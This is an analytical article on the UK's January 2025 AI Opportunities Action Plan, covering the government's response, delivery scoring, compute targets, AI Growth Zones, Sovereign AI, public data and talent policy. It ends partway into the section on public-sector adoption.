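# The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and its fifty recommendations

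## Who wrote the plan, what it argues and what the government agreed to

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is a report on artificial intelligence that the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for Keir Starmer's British government. Its fifty recommendations range from new supercomputers to visas and copyright law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had commissioned the report, published it on 13 January 2025. On the same day DSIT published a companion paper, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), with an answer and a delivery date for each recommendation. In the response, ministers often undertook to do less than Clifford had advised.

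### Clifford, his commission and his interests

Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, commissioned the plan in July 2024, within days of the general election. In a statement to Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), Kyle described Clifford as a tech entrepreneur and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that funds high-risk research. Clifford also co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in people starting technology companies. He says on his website that he led the preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park as the prime minister's representative. Before that, he led the design of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the state body that tests the most capable AI models.

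Clifford's brief contained four questions, recorded in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies. The first two were how Britain could build a globally competitive AI sector, and how it could adopt AI to raise growth and serve the government's five "missions", its headline goals. The other two were how AI could change the way citizens deal with the state, and how ministers could strengthen what adoption depends on, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and regulation. All four are about getting more out of AI rather than its possible downsides, which helps to explain the shape of Clifford's argument.

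On publication day, Starmer made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser. The role was unpaid, according to the UK government (2025), and Clifford reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary while helping to deliver his own recommendations. That June, Nugent (2025) reported his departure in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*. According to Research Live's *Government's AI adviser to depart for personal reasons*, he would leave at the end of July to spend more time with a sick relative but remain chair of Entrepreneur First and ARIA.

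His investments drew criticism. For *Revealed*, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale used a freedom of information request to obtain a list of his interests, which DSIT had refused to publish in full. The list covered nearly 500 technology firms, 449 of them through Entrepreneur First. George Havenhand of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption objected that the department had kept hundreds of declared interests from public view. *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, also by Democracy for Sale, reported that the public register omitted his seat on the advisory committee of Hakluyt Capital, an investment fund, although he had told DSIT about it. ARIA (2025) listed the seat in its own register two days after the plan came out.

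Clifford replied that careful management of conflicts was "obviously crucial" and that he believed DSIT's safeguards achieved it. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to an earlier information request repeats the department's position that he had declared all relevant conflicts to its permanent secretary, its most senior official. A February 2025 update to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) records that he also sold his shares in the AI company Faculty Science. Going by these documents, the failure to publish was the department's, and Clifford had disclosed more than the public could see. Disclosure does not remove every concern, however, because several recommendations would steer public money or contracts towards start-ups, in which he was a large investor. Kobie's *Who is Matt Clifford?* quotes the film director Beeban Kidron, who made the same point about his views on copyright,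 saying that a policy will sound like a great idea "if you only listen to those who stand to benefit".

### Three parts and four principles

Clifford divided the plan into three very unequal parts. The first, on foundations, contains recommendations 1 to 30 and begins with "compute", the computing power used to train and run AI systems. He asks for a much larger AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded AI supercomputers that British researchers and small firms can apply to use. He also proposes AI Growth Zones, designated areas where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity supply. Recommendations 7 to 13 concern data, and above all the National Data Library, a government programme for making public-sector data available to researchers and companies. Nine more deal with skills and recruiting foreign talent.

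Recommendations 23 to 30, the last of the foundations, cover regulation and safety. Clifford wanted the government to keep supporting AISI, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He favoured regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a company may use a product under relaxed or adapted rules. He also called for reform of the law on text and data mining, the bulk copying of works so that software can analyse them, including to train AI.

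The second part, recommendations 31 to 49, is about adoption. Clifford proposed that government use a method called "scan, pilot, scale", which means finding promising uses of AI, testing them cheaply, and then spreading the ones that work. The rest covers state purchasing and help for private firms that are slow to adopt AI.

The third part, on homegrown AI, contains only recommendation 50, the most ambitious of the fifty. It proposes a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in AI companies and negotiate with them on the state's behalf. The unit's purpose is to give Britain a stake in frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Clifford wanted the country to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", and based the proposal on the agencies that directed industrial growth in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s.

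Four principles run through the plan:

- Be on the side of innovators.
- Invest in becoming a great customer, so that government purchasing improves services and shapes the market.
- Crowd in capital and talent, because Britain is a medium-sized country with little public money to spare.
- Build on existing strengths and on promising new fields, particularly AI for science and robotics.

Under the first principle, ministers should test whether every measure benefits people and organisations trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK. Clifford discusses privacy, public trust and job losses under particular recommendations, but he doesn't make any of them a principle.

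### The asymmetric bet

Near the start of the plan, Clifford argues that the government should spend heavily on AI even though money is short and the technology's future is uncertain. He judges that experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue. If it does, being the home of advanced AI "could be the difference" between shaping science, technology and work and watching others abroad shape them. If progress slows, Britain will still gain from using today's best systems and from the infrastructure and talent it has built up. He therefore considers spending too little much riskier than spending too much, and calls this "a crucial asymmetric bet".

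The reasoning can be put as an inequality. Investment is worth making if

B + pS > C

where B is the benefit that arrives even if progress slows, p is the chance that progress continues, S is the extra value to Britain of the stake it would then have, and C is the full cost. Clifford has something to say about every term except the last. For B he offers an additional £400 billion for the economy by 2030, a figure he takes from a paper by the consultancy Public First called *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*. For p he points to the growth of computing power, with frontier models in 2024 using 10,000 times as much in training as those of 2019. But he puts no total cost on the fifty recommendations, and the government response left much of the policy and funding to a spending review later in 2025.

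Clifford leaves several drawbacks out of the bet, though he mentions them elsewhere. Money spent on AI can't be spent on other things, which matters in what he calls a "tight fiscal situation". Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and some workers will lose their jobs. There is also a reason to wait before buying hardware. According to one of the plan's footnotes, on current trends each pound spent on AI chips will buy eight times as much computing by 2030. Clifford would presumably reply that a country that waits forgoes the "learning by doing" on which later industries depend. That argument has some force for skills and engineering experience, but less for hardware.

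The plan defends its safest and riskiest spending with the same argument, that AI will be worthwhile even if progress slows. This works well for adoption, since a hospital can use today's diagnostic software whatever happens at the frontier. It works much less well for recommendation 50, because a state-backed challenger to the leading AI companies could be worth very little if progress stalls, and Clifford accepts that the market alone will not fund one.

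Even the safe part of the plan depends on government data that AI tools can use. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which promotes better use of data, said that critical shortcomings stood in the way of the plan's aims. Its research had found that AI tools often gave wrong answers about public services because government departments often publish data in formats the tools cannot use well, a problem that buying more AI would not fix.

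Clifford expected publicly controlled computing to be the smallest share of what the country used and private investors to build most of the rest, so less public money is at stake than the plan's ambition suggests. He was also open about the gamble. His conclusion tells the government to "absorb some risk" because business as usual is not an option. *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading*, a column in Computer Weekly, called the plan "a good paper" and said this conclusion summed it up best. Clifford's argument is a strong one against doing nothing, but it gives a minister little help in deciding how much to spend or which of the fifty recommendations to spend it on.

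### What the government accepted

Starmer wrote in the foreword to the government response that he was happy to endorse the plan and "take the recommendations forward". Many accounts have since recast this as acceptance of all fifty. The Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI* says the prime minister agreed to take every one forward, and the OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) entry, which an analyst added in July 2026, still describes a commitment to act on all fifty.

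The table in the response, however, marks only 47 recommendations "Agree". Two are marked "Partially agree": number 13, on a licensed set of British media for training AI, and number 21, on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. Number 24, on text and data mining, has no verdict, only a statement that the government "has launched a consultation".

"Agree" also covers promises of very different strength. For thirteen of the 47, DSIT undertook no more than to explore, scope or consider the idea, or to give further details later. Six of those thirteen, recommendations 7 to 12 on data, share a single paragraph repeated word for word. Elsewhere officials agreed and quietly changed the request:

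| Recommendation | What Clifford asked for | What DSIT agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A long-term compute plan backed by a 10-year investment commitment | A compute strategy and a 10-year "roadmap" |
| 28 | Require all regulators to report each year on how they have enabled AI innovation | Request reports from regulators with significant AI activities |
| 36 | Pay for AI staff of at least 75% of the private-sector rate, among other hiring measures | Build on existing work to hire external AI talent |

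### How the government counts delivery

On 29 January 2026 the government published a progress report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), and a public dashboard tracking each action. The government said it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* attributes the dashboard to Number 10's data science team, so the government was assessing its own progress.

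Progress is measured against the "commitments" ministers made, which may fall well short of what Clifford recommended. For every entry from 36 to 44, the delivery date in the government's response is the date of an update. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, blurred the difference between commitments and recommendations in her foreword to the progress report when she wrote that the government had met 38 actions, "three-quarters of the Plan".

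Recommendation 4, on AI Growth Zones, shows that the government can keep a promise without achieving the recommendation's aim. Clifford wanted the zones to speed up the building of data centres. DSIT promised to deliver a first zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, if it could agree a partnership with a private developer, and, by spring 2025, to set out a process for choosing more. Ministers could keep the promise about a selection process without any new data centre opening. A year later the government had designated five zones. The trade association techUK, in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), counted zone designation among the areas of notable progress on the dashboard, but DSIT listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

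techUK saw the same pattern across the dashboard. Many of the actions closest to practical effect, such as spreading successful pilots nationally and helping small firms adopt AI, were still in progress.

The scoring was not always lenient. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, and that no work had been done to reform text and data mining. If launching a consultation had been enough, DSIT could have marked the text and data mining recommendation as met in January 2025. The figure of 38 is therefore best read as a count of official steps taken. It appears to be the last total the government published.

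### The plan after Starmer

By late July 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and one of his first acts was to abolish DSIT, the department responsible for the plan. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out where DSIT's work went. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation joined business and trade in a renamed department, while the culture department took over telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service.

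A new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet now directs the government's AI strategy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it. He had been Starmer's science minister and had presented the plan to the House of Lords in January 2025.

Clifford had asked for "senior and visible leadership", which the Taskforce nominally provides. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, was doubtful. The government's AI incubator was going to the culture department and business adoption of AI to the business department, so he thought it unclear how much of AI policy the AI minister would oversee. He saw a risk that Burnham had divided AI policy among too many departments for anyone to grasp it.

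It is harder to establish whether the plan still guides policy. Burnham's government does not seem to have withdrawn it, and the OECD entry of July 2026 lists it as active. Work that began under the plan continues. The Cabinet Office published *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), which follow from recommendation 48, in June and was still correcting them in November. In October the Chancellor announced new money for AISI and for state investment in British AI companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But when the government launched the Taskforce, in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), it described the Taskforce's purpose at length without mentioning the plan. Burnham's own emphasis has also been different. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published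 on 30 November, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The institutions and programmes that Clifford proposed have outlasted the government that commissioned him, but there is little sign that ministers still work from his fifty recommendations.

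## Computing power, AI Growth Zones and UK Sovereign AI

Clifford put computing power first among his recommendations and state-backed AI companies last, but the two depend on each other. A British company needs thousands of chips to train an advanced model, and the state has little to offer such a company unless it controls some chips itself.

### Who should own the computers

In the plan, Clifford sorts the compute that Britain will need by location and control:

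- Sovereign compute is owned by the public sector, or the public sector decides who uses it. It serves national research priorities, lets academics and start-ups train models, and keeps critical services running if the market is disrupted.
- Domestic compute stands in Britain, but private companies own and operate it.
- International compute is in friendly countries. British researchers reach it through agreements such as the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European programme for shared supercomputers.

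Clifford expects the sovereign share to be the smallest. He gives no calculation, but most AI computing serves paying customers, so private investors will build it, and the state needs only enough to support research and to act quickly in an emergency.

Later estimates support his view. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the consultancy Technopolis put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. The first two AIRR machines together have 6,472 chips. Running nonstop all year, they would supply about 57 million chip-hours, less than 0.2% of that demand. Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of demand, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. The 15% figure may come from its survey, in which users of national facilities were probably over-represented.

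In June 2026, the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models, according to Olson's *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (2026). The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* presents this as the entire case for sovereign AI, because a country that rents its AI from abroad leaves someone else holding "the off switch". The university has an interest here, since it hosts Britain's fastest supercomputer and the machine's creators want money for a bigger one. Its argument also depends on Britain having a good model it is free to run, since publicly owned chips can't replace the lost models without one, and the chips themselves come from American companies.

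### The arithmetic of twentyfold

Recommendation 2 is that the government should expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) at least 20-fold by 2030. Clifford gives his assumptions about cost and need in two footnotes, one of which supports the target better than the other.

On cost, he combines the eightfold gain in computation per pound by 2030 with an assumption that the chips will need four times less power. If the second figure means power per operation, the sums are:

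- Cost: 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times today's
- Power: 20 ÷ 4 = 5 times today's

This is why Clifford says the expansion needs much less than 20 times the investment. But the calculation covers only chips and assumes the government buys them all at 2030 prices. An eightfold gain over five years is about 50% a year, so a pound spent in 2027 would buy only about 2.3 times as much as in 2025. Clifford also wanted the expansion to begin within six months, which means buying some capacity early, at a worse price.

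The budget looks reasonable by this measure. Salmon puts the cost of the AIRR's first stage at £250 million, and 2.5 times that is £625 million. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets aside over £1 billion for the expansion, which leaves some room for early purchases, buildings and running costs.

Clifford assumes that compute requirements will keep growing fourfold each year, which is a 1,024-fold increase over five years. He describes the AIRR's expansion as having to "run to stand still", but a twentyfold expansion would match only about 26 months of that growth. By 2030 the AIRR would have fallen behind requirements by a factor of about 50.

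Elsewhere he cites 10,000-fold growth in frontier training compute between 2019 and 2024, a faster rate of 6.3 times a year, and expects similar growth by 2029. He doesn't reconcile the two rates. In the roadmap, ministers also forecast a 10,000-fold rise in frontier demand by the end of the decade, but they kept the target at 20-fold.

Demand across the country is growing more slowly. Technopolis expects it to reach 1.1 trillion chip-hours a year by 2031, about 30 times the present level.

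| What is growing | Growth over about five years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR capacity, if the government meets its target | 20 times | 1.8 times |
| British demand for AI compute, as forecast by Technopolis | 28 to 33 times | 2 times |
| Compute requirements in Clifford's footnote | 1,024 times | 4 times |
| Compute used to train frontier models, 2019 to 2024 | 10,000 times | 6.3 times |

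The target is therefore defensible for a research facility, because it would nearly keep up with ordinary demand. Clifford promised only that it would allow "the training of multiple AI models a year", and did not say how large the models would be. But twentyfold growth would leave the AIRR further from the frontier in 2030 than it was in 2025, which matters because he hopes Britain will have companies at the frontier.

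### How far the expansion has got

The government published the roadmap in July 2025, about when Clifford's six-month deadline fell. It committed up to £2 billion by 2030, covering about half of the ten years Clifford had wanted the plan to span. The total includes money for the AIRR and up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. That machine is for science in general, a need that Clifford had left out of his review but had urged ministers to settle soon.

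The roadmap gives the AIRR's computing power in AI exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, and "AI" means that the calculations use less precise arithmetic, which is enough for AI models. The AIRR had 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 and should have 420 by 2030.

Nearly all of the 21 came from Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which opened in July 2025. Cambridge's Dawn, with 1,024 Intel chips, supplied the rest. Narayan (2026) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that both machines had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at the launch nine months earlier.

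The first real addition was Zenith, which Cambridge launched in June 2026. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that it cost £36 million and was meant to increase the centre's computing power sixfold. DSIT had promised that increase by spring. Zenith uses AMD chips, so the AIRR now has three chip suppliers. Clifford had wanted a mix of suppliers so that the AIRR would not depend on any one of them. Zenith's two systems entered the June 2026 Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers at 67th and 68th, according to Capacity's *AMD powers 41pc of new Top500 systems*.

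The government does not seem to have published a new total in exaFLOPS, but assuming that each of Dawn's chips was as fast as one of Isambard-AI's gives an upper limit, since this almost certainly overstates Dawn's speed. Dawn would then have supplied about 3.3 of the original 21 exaFLOPS, and a sixfold increase at Cambridge would bring the AIRR to about 38. That is less than double the starting point and 9% of the 2030 target.

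Most of the growth will have to come late. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) announced a £750 million supercomputer for the AIRR, separate from the Edinburgh machine. It will combine several kinds of chip and is due to be deployed in 2030, according to the government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. DSIT has also earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity, which could arrive sooner. Buying late makes sense while chips are quickly getting cheaper, but it leaves little time to recover if the large machine is delayed, and it does not help researchers who need capacity now.

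Those researchers have made good use of the existing computing power. Salmon summarises an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and counted 414 projects at 43 universities. About two-fifths of users said access had led to innovations, new products or new services. A companion report for the same department estimated that public spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1. The users' answers are direct evidence that they find the machines useful, though they got the computing for free. The sixfold return is an estimate of benefits that have mostly yet to arrive.

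London Economics found that capacity had been sufficient in the period it studied, but that this was starting to change. Sovereign AI, the state's new investment fund, reported in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that it had received over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million GPU hours, which is more than Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply in a year. Other countries are also building supercomputers, and between November 2025 and November 2026 Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the Top500 and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

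Recommendation 3 matters more because compute is scarce. Clifford wanted programme directors to be free to give large amounts of compute to a few promising projects, as DARPA, the American defence research agency, does with money. He warned that spreading compute thinly "will have little impact". DSIT marked the recommendation "Agree" but promised only "mission-focused plans" for allocation. The ordinary access routes still provide modest amounts of compute. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the largest offered up to 150,000 GPU hours over six months, equivalent to running about 34 chips continuously, which is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one. Ministers guaranteed separate access for AISI and the Sovereign AI unit, so projects that either body chooses to support could receive larger allocations.

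### AI Growth Zones

Clifford relied on private money for domestic compute and asked the state to remove obstacles. A data centre needs land, planning permission and a large connection to the electricity grid, and developers can wait years for the grid connection. AI Growth Zones are meant to shorten that wait. Clifford favoured places with spare energy capacity, including post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland, so that the new data centres would also help struggling local economies.

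He suggested Culham as the pilot. The site is the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which researches nuclear fusion, and has land and a substantial power supply. DSIT planned to find a private partner to build a data centre there, starting at 100 megawatts (MW) and growing to 500 MW. In return for the site, the government hoped to secure some dedicated computing capacity for the public sector. Culham would therefore provide both domestic and sovereign compute, and would test whether the state can obtain capacity by offering land and power instead of cash.

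Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) equates 90 MW in continuous use with the electricity consumption of about 315,000 typical British homes. At the same rate, Culham would use as much electricity as 350,000 homes at first and 1.75 million at full size.

The five zones are in Culham, North East England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Each receives £5 million to encourage local use of AI, and the Scottish and North East zones also get discounted energy. In its progress report, DSIT credited the five with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and creating more than 15,000 jobs.

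Both figures are best read as forecasts, because DSIT published no matching figures for buildings completed, power connected or people already at work. Even if all the investment and jobs arrive, the investment comes to nearly £1.9 million per job. Data centres employ few people for their cost, so the zones are better at adding computing power than at reviving a local economy.

Ministers have been careless with such totals before. In January 2025 DSIT wrote of £25 billion of private investment in data centres "announced" since the previous July. Six months later, in the roadmap, ministers gave the figure for the past year as £44 billion and left out the word "announced". A company can announce a data centre before it has permission, power or customers, and can cancel it at little cost. The press has since called some of the sums attached to Britain's AI projects "phantom investments".

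OpenAI has paused Stargate UK, a project it announced in September 2025 with Nvidia and the British data-centre firm Nscale. It had named Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, as one of the sites. Cobalt Park is part of the North East AI Growth Zone, so the pause counts against the zones, because designation was not enough to keep a leading customer.

Euronews reported in September 2026 that another troubled project, a British start-up's data centre billed as the country's biggest AI supercomputer, might have to wait until the 2030s for enough power. The planned size, 50 MW rising to 90 MW, matches Nscale's site at Loughton in Essex, which lies outside all five zones, so the delay is weaker evidence about them. If anything, it supports Clifford's view that electricity is the main obstacle, but not yet his proposed solution.

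DSIT's remedy for slow progress was an AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit, which will help developers obtain power, planning permission and "offtake", meaning customers who commit to using the capacity. Clifford had assumed that customers would come without such help once land and power were available.

### UK Sovereign AI

In Recommendation 50, Clifford argues that by 2030 Britain may need "national champions", British companies competing at the frontier of AI, for its economic and national security. He doesn't expect the market to fund a challenger unaided for at least two or three years, so he wants the state to choose important areas of research and make "concentrated bets" in them, as well as making Britain a good place to build AI.

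Clifford took two agencies as models. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry promoted Japanese companies by steering credit, foreign currency and technology licences towards industries it wanted to grow. Singapore's Economic Development Board mostly attracted foreign companies, courting manufacturers with land, tax incentives and help in setting up. Clifford wants the unit to do both, and proposes that it create new firms, back existing start-ups and form partnerships with companies already at the frontier.

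The comparison is weaker than it looks because Japan and Singapore were catching up in industries such as steel, shipbuilding and electronics, where the technology was already well understood. A state agency could see what had worked and help companies copy it. At the frontier of AI, nobody knows which method will succeed, and the leaders are spending more each year. Clifford also counts DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", although Google has owned it since 2014. The laboratory and its researchers have stayed in London, but an American company receives the profits and makes the final decisions, which is the outcome recommendation 50 is supposed to prevent.

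Clifford wanted the unit to offer companies direct investment, sites for computing, access to public data, help recruiting from abroad and close links with the security services. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the economic gains and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. DSIT agreed to the recommendation in January 2025, but it left direct investment off its list of what the unit would offer and did not say what companies would give in return. Without shares or some other contractual claim, the state would have had to rely on companies' goodwill for any benefit.

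The unit's funding came later, reaching up to £500 million by January 2026, and HM Treasury announced a further £60 million in October. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes a separate £60 million for AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London. The government appointed James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, as the unit's chair. The unit now operates much like a venture fund, but it can also give start-ups time on the AIRR. In June 2026 it doubled the computing power available to the companies it supports.

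The unit's £560 million budget is tiny compared with spending by leading AI developers. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, published by Fortune in November 2026, reported that Anthropic alone had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The unit's budget is worth about $750 million, or roughly one part in 1,200 of that. The British state could not fund a rival developer with anything like this budget, or expect to gain much influence over an existing one by investing in it. The commitments are spread over several years and are not the price of the company, so the comparison does not show what a shareholding would cost.

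A small fund can still be useful if it invests where a little money matters. Clifford stresses one such area, AI for science. Britain has strong researchers in the field, and the state owns laboratories and data that a rival can't simply buy. One of the unit's first investments was in OpenBind, a consortium producing a data set on molecular structure for drug discovery. Once the data exist, many British companies can train models on them, so the benefit doesn't depend on any one company succeeding.

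Chips are the other main focus. Under the hardware plan of June 2026, the Sovereign AI fund gives priority to compute, and the government has promised to spend £150 million on new chips for inference, the running of models after training. This is an advance market commitment, in which the state promises to buy a product that meets its requirements and the company uses that promise to raise money and finish the work. Another £250 million will buy other specialised hardware for the AIRR. The state gets working computers for its money, and a young firm gets its first large customer, which is often harder to find than an investor.

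Olson also argues for modest aims in software. She thinks Britain may have more success with AI that is good enough for a bank or an oil company to use as a backup than France has had trying to build a rival to OpenAI. Such a backup would have been useful in June 2026, and a British company wouldn't need to lead the world to provide it.

One objection to all these narrower bets is that general models may overtake specialised ones, leaving Britain with good companies in fields that the frontier developers have absorbed. The risk is greatest for scientific software and second-best language models. It is smaller for chips and rare data, because the frontier developers need both and would have to buy them. An investor with £560 million has a better chance of owning part of a supplier to those developers than of creating a new frontier developer, although such a holding would be much less than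 the "stake in frontier AI" that Clifford asked for.

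## Public data, talent and AI in public services

Britain buys its AI chips from foreign companies, but the state holds data that no foreign company has. Clifford wanted ministers to make better use of that data, train and recruit more people who can build AI, and use AI far more widely in public services.

### The National Data Library

Developers have already trained their models on much of what is freely available online. In the plan, Clifford therefore particularly values data that current models were not trained on and that contains new information about the world. Examples include scientific measurements and health records.

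Recommendation 7 is that the government should quickly identify at least five high-impact public data sets to open to researchers and companies, after considering their economic and social value, privacy, national security and public trust. In Recommendation 8, Clifford wanted the state to decide what data to collect, instead of only releasing what it already has. Departments collect data to run services. A benefits office, for example, records what it needs to pay a claim, so the facts most useful to a researcher may be missing. UK Biobank, which Clifford held up as an achievement to build on, was set up for research. It recruited about half a million volunteers and gathered genetic and health data from them so that scientists could study disease. He suggested finding similar opportunities through open calls for researchers and companies to propose new data sets.

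He also wanted to offer data together with computing time. A start-up can rent chips in many countries but can get some British data only from Britain, so offering both gives it a reason to settle there. This is also safer, because researchers who can run their models next to the data don't need to copy large, sensitive data sets.

In January 2025 ministers promised only to explore these ideas. A year later DSIT reported that the library had more than £100 million, and that it had published guidelines on preparing government data for AI and opened its first call for proposals. The call was meant to gauge demand, so it was closer to a survey than to a fund for new data sets.

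The government and Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research, have committed up to £600 million to the Health Data Research Service, which is meant to give researchers a single secure point of access to regional and national health data. The service was still at an early stage in January 2026, when it appointed Melanie Ivarsson as its chief executive.

DSIT gave that service as one of two examples of high-impact data sets it had "begun to unlock". The other, the AI Education Content Store, was still in development. It is a collection of curriculum and assessment material meant to make AI tools more accurate for teachers. Neither was a finished data set, and Clifford had asked for five. DSIT also planned to pair data with compute by linking the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol to a new data facility, and Edinburgh's next national supercomputer to the city's International Data Facility.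 The clearest case of the state paying for new data was OpenBind, a drug-discovery consortium that received £8 million from the Sovereign AI unit rather than from the library.

Old computer systems may slow the library. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that government data was often poor and locked in outdated systems. Of the 72 highest-risk systems that the government had made a priority, 21 still had no money for repairs. A department whose software can't export clean data may be unable to follow the new guidelines, even if it agrees with them.

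Privacy is the main objection to opening up more of this data. Witnesses told the committee that expanding AI without public confidence could provoke a backlash or lead people to withdraw consent for the use of their data. Withdrawals would also harm research, because the people who leave would probably differ from those who stay, and a model trained on the remaining data would work less well for the missing groups. The government's record on openness did little to build public confidence. By January 2025, departments had published only 33 records on the official website that explains how the public sector uses algorithms.

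DSIT accepted that it had to become "demonstrably trustworthy" and promised strong safeguards for the library. For the most sensitive material, Clifford suggested synthetic data, artificial records that reproduce the patterns in real ones. Synthetic records that follow the originals closely are more useful but may reveal more about real people. Letting researchers work on real data inside a secure system avoids part of that problem, but it does not address the objection some people have to companies profiting from their records at all.

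Clifford called government data "a public asset" and said its valuation needed careful thought, but he proposed no method for setting a price. The state can license the same data many times, but it can't easily withdraw data once a company has trained a model on it. A high fee would shut out the start-ups Clifford wanted to help, while free access would most benefit large companies with the computing power to exploit the data. Taking a share of later profits would avoid both problems, and is close to what Clifford wanted from the companies that UK Sovereign AI supports.

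### Training many people and recruiting a few

Clifford wanted Britain to train tens of thousands of additional AI professionals by 2030, and to increase its share of the world's top 1,000 AI researchers.

The training target rests on internal DSIT estimates. Clifford called the available figures "imprecise and outdated", since the last government-funded survey of the AI labour market dated from 2020, and in recommendation 14 he asks ministers to measure the skills gap before doing anything else. The size of the target is still plausible. British universities produced 46,000 graduates from AI-relevant courses in 2022, the most in Europe, and at that rate would produce 230,000 over five years. If "tens of thousands" means 50,000, Britain would need about a fifth more graduates than that. But many of those graduates will never work in AI, so the increase would have to be larger.

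Ministers have since given more prominence to a different target, which is to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. By January 2026 their industry partners had delivered over a million free courses. These may help people use AI at work, but their number is a poor measure of progress towards Clifford's target, because a free course does not make someone an AI professional and one person can take several. DSIT's £7.8 million programme to help universities run practical AI degrees and traineeships is closer to what he had in mind.

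Clifford proposed a flagship scholarship, initially for 100 undergraduates and master's students from Britain and abroad, with the prestige of the Rhodes or Fulbright schemes. The government created two schemes. The Spärck AI scholarship pays tuition and living costs for hundreds of master's students at nine universities, while TechGrad supports British undergraduates, with up to 350 in its first year and up to 900 a year later. Together they offer many more places than Clifford proposed. Prestige takes longer to build and depends partly on how hard a scholarship is to win, so the larger numbers may reduce it.

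Recommendation 20 was to create a headhunting team as good as those of the top AI companies, to bring "a small number of elite individuals" to Britain. DSIT's response said only that it would consider how to do this. It then set up a recruitment team with staff from companies including Google DeepMind, and credited it with helping AISI grow to more than 100 technical staff, among them former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a success in hiring for the state, but weaker evidence that the team can bring people into the country, because DSIT did not say how many recruits had moved from abroad, and Clifford had already pointed to AISI's recruitment as the success to build on. In January 2026 ministers also doubled the resources of a separate Global Talent Taskforce, which helps leading researchers and companies relocate.

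Visas were the one part of the talent programme on which the government only partly agreed. The High Potential Individual visa lets recent graduates of selected foreign universities come to Britain without a job offer. Clifford noted that the list of universities left out the Indian Institutes of Technology and, since 2020, Carnegie Mellon University, although both produce some of the world's best AI graduates. DSIT replied that these graduates could use other routes, such as the Skilled Worker and Global Talent visas. They can, but a Skilled Worker needs a sponsoring employer and Global Talent applicants must show exceptional ability or promise, so neither suits a new graduate who wants to come first and then join or found a company. By January 2026 the government had expanded the High Potential Individual route and was offering to refund visa fees for some researchers. DSIT's account of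 the change named no universities, so it is unclear whether graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology and Carnegie Mellon now qualify.

Clifford argued that searching for elite talent would be worthwhile if a single recruit founded the next DeepMind or OpenAI. He justified mass training differently, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy than from inventing it first. If Ding is right, mass training matters more than elite recruitment, but it is also where the government's measure of progress is least informative.

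### Scan, pilot, scale

Clifford's method for government is meant to prevent the waste of buying a large system before anyone knows whether it works, or of failing to spread a good tool beyond the office that invented it.

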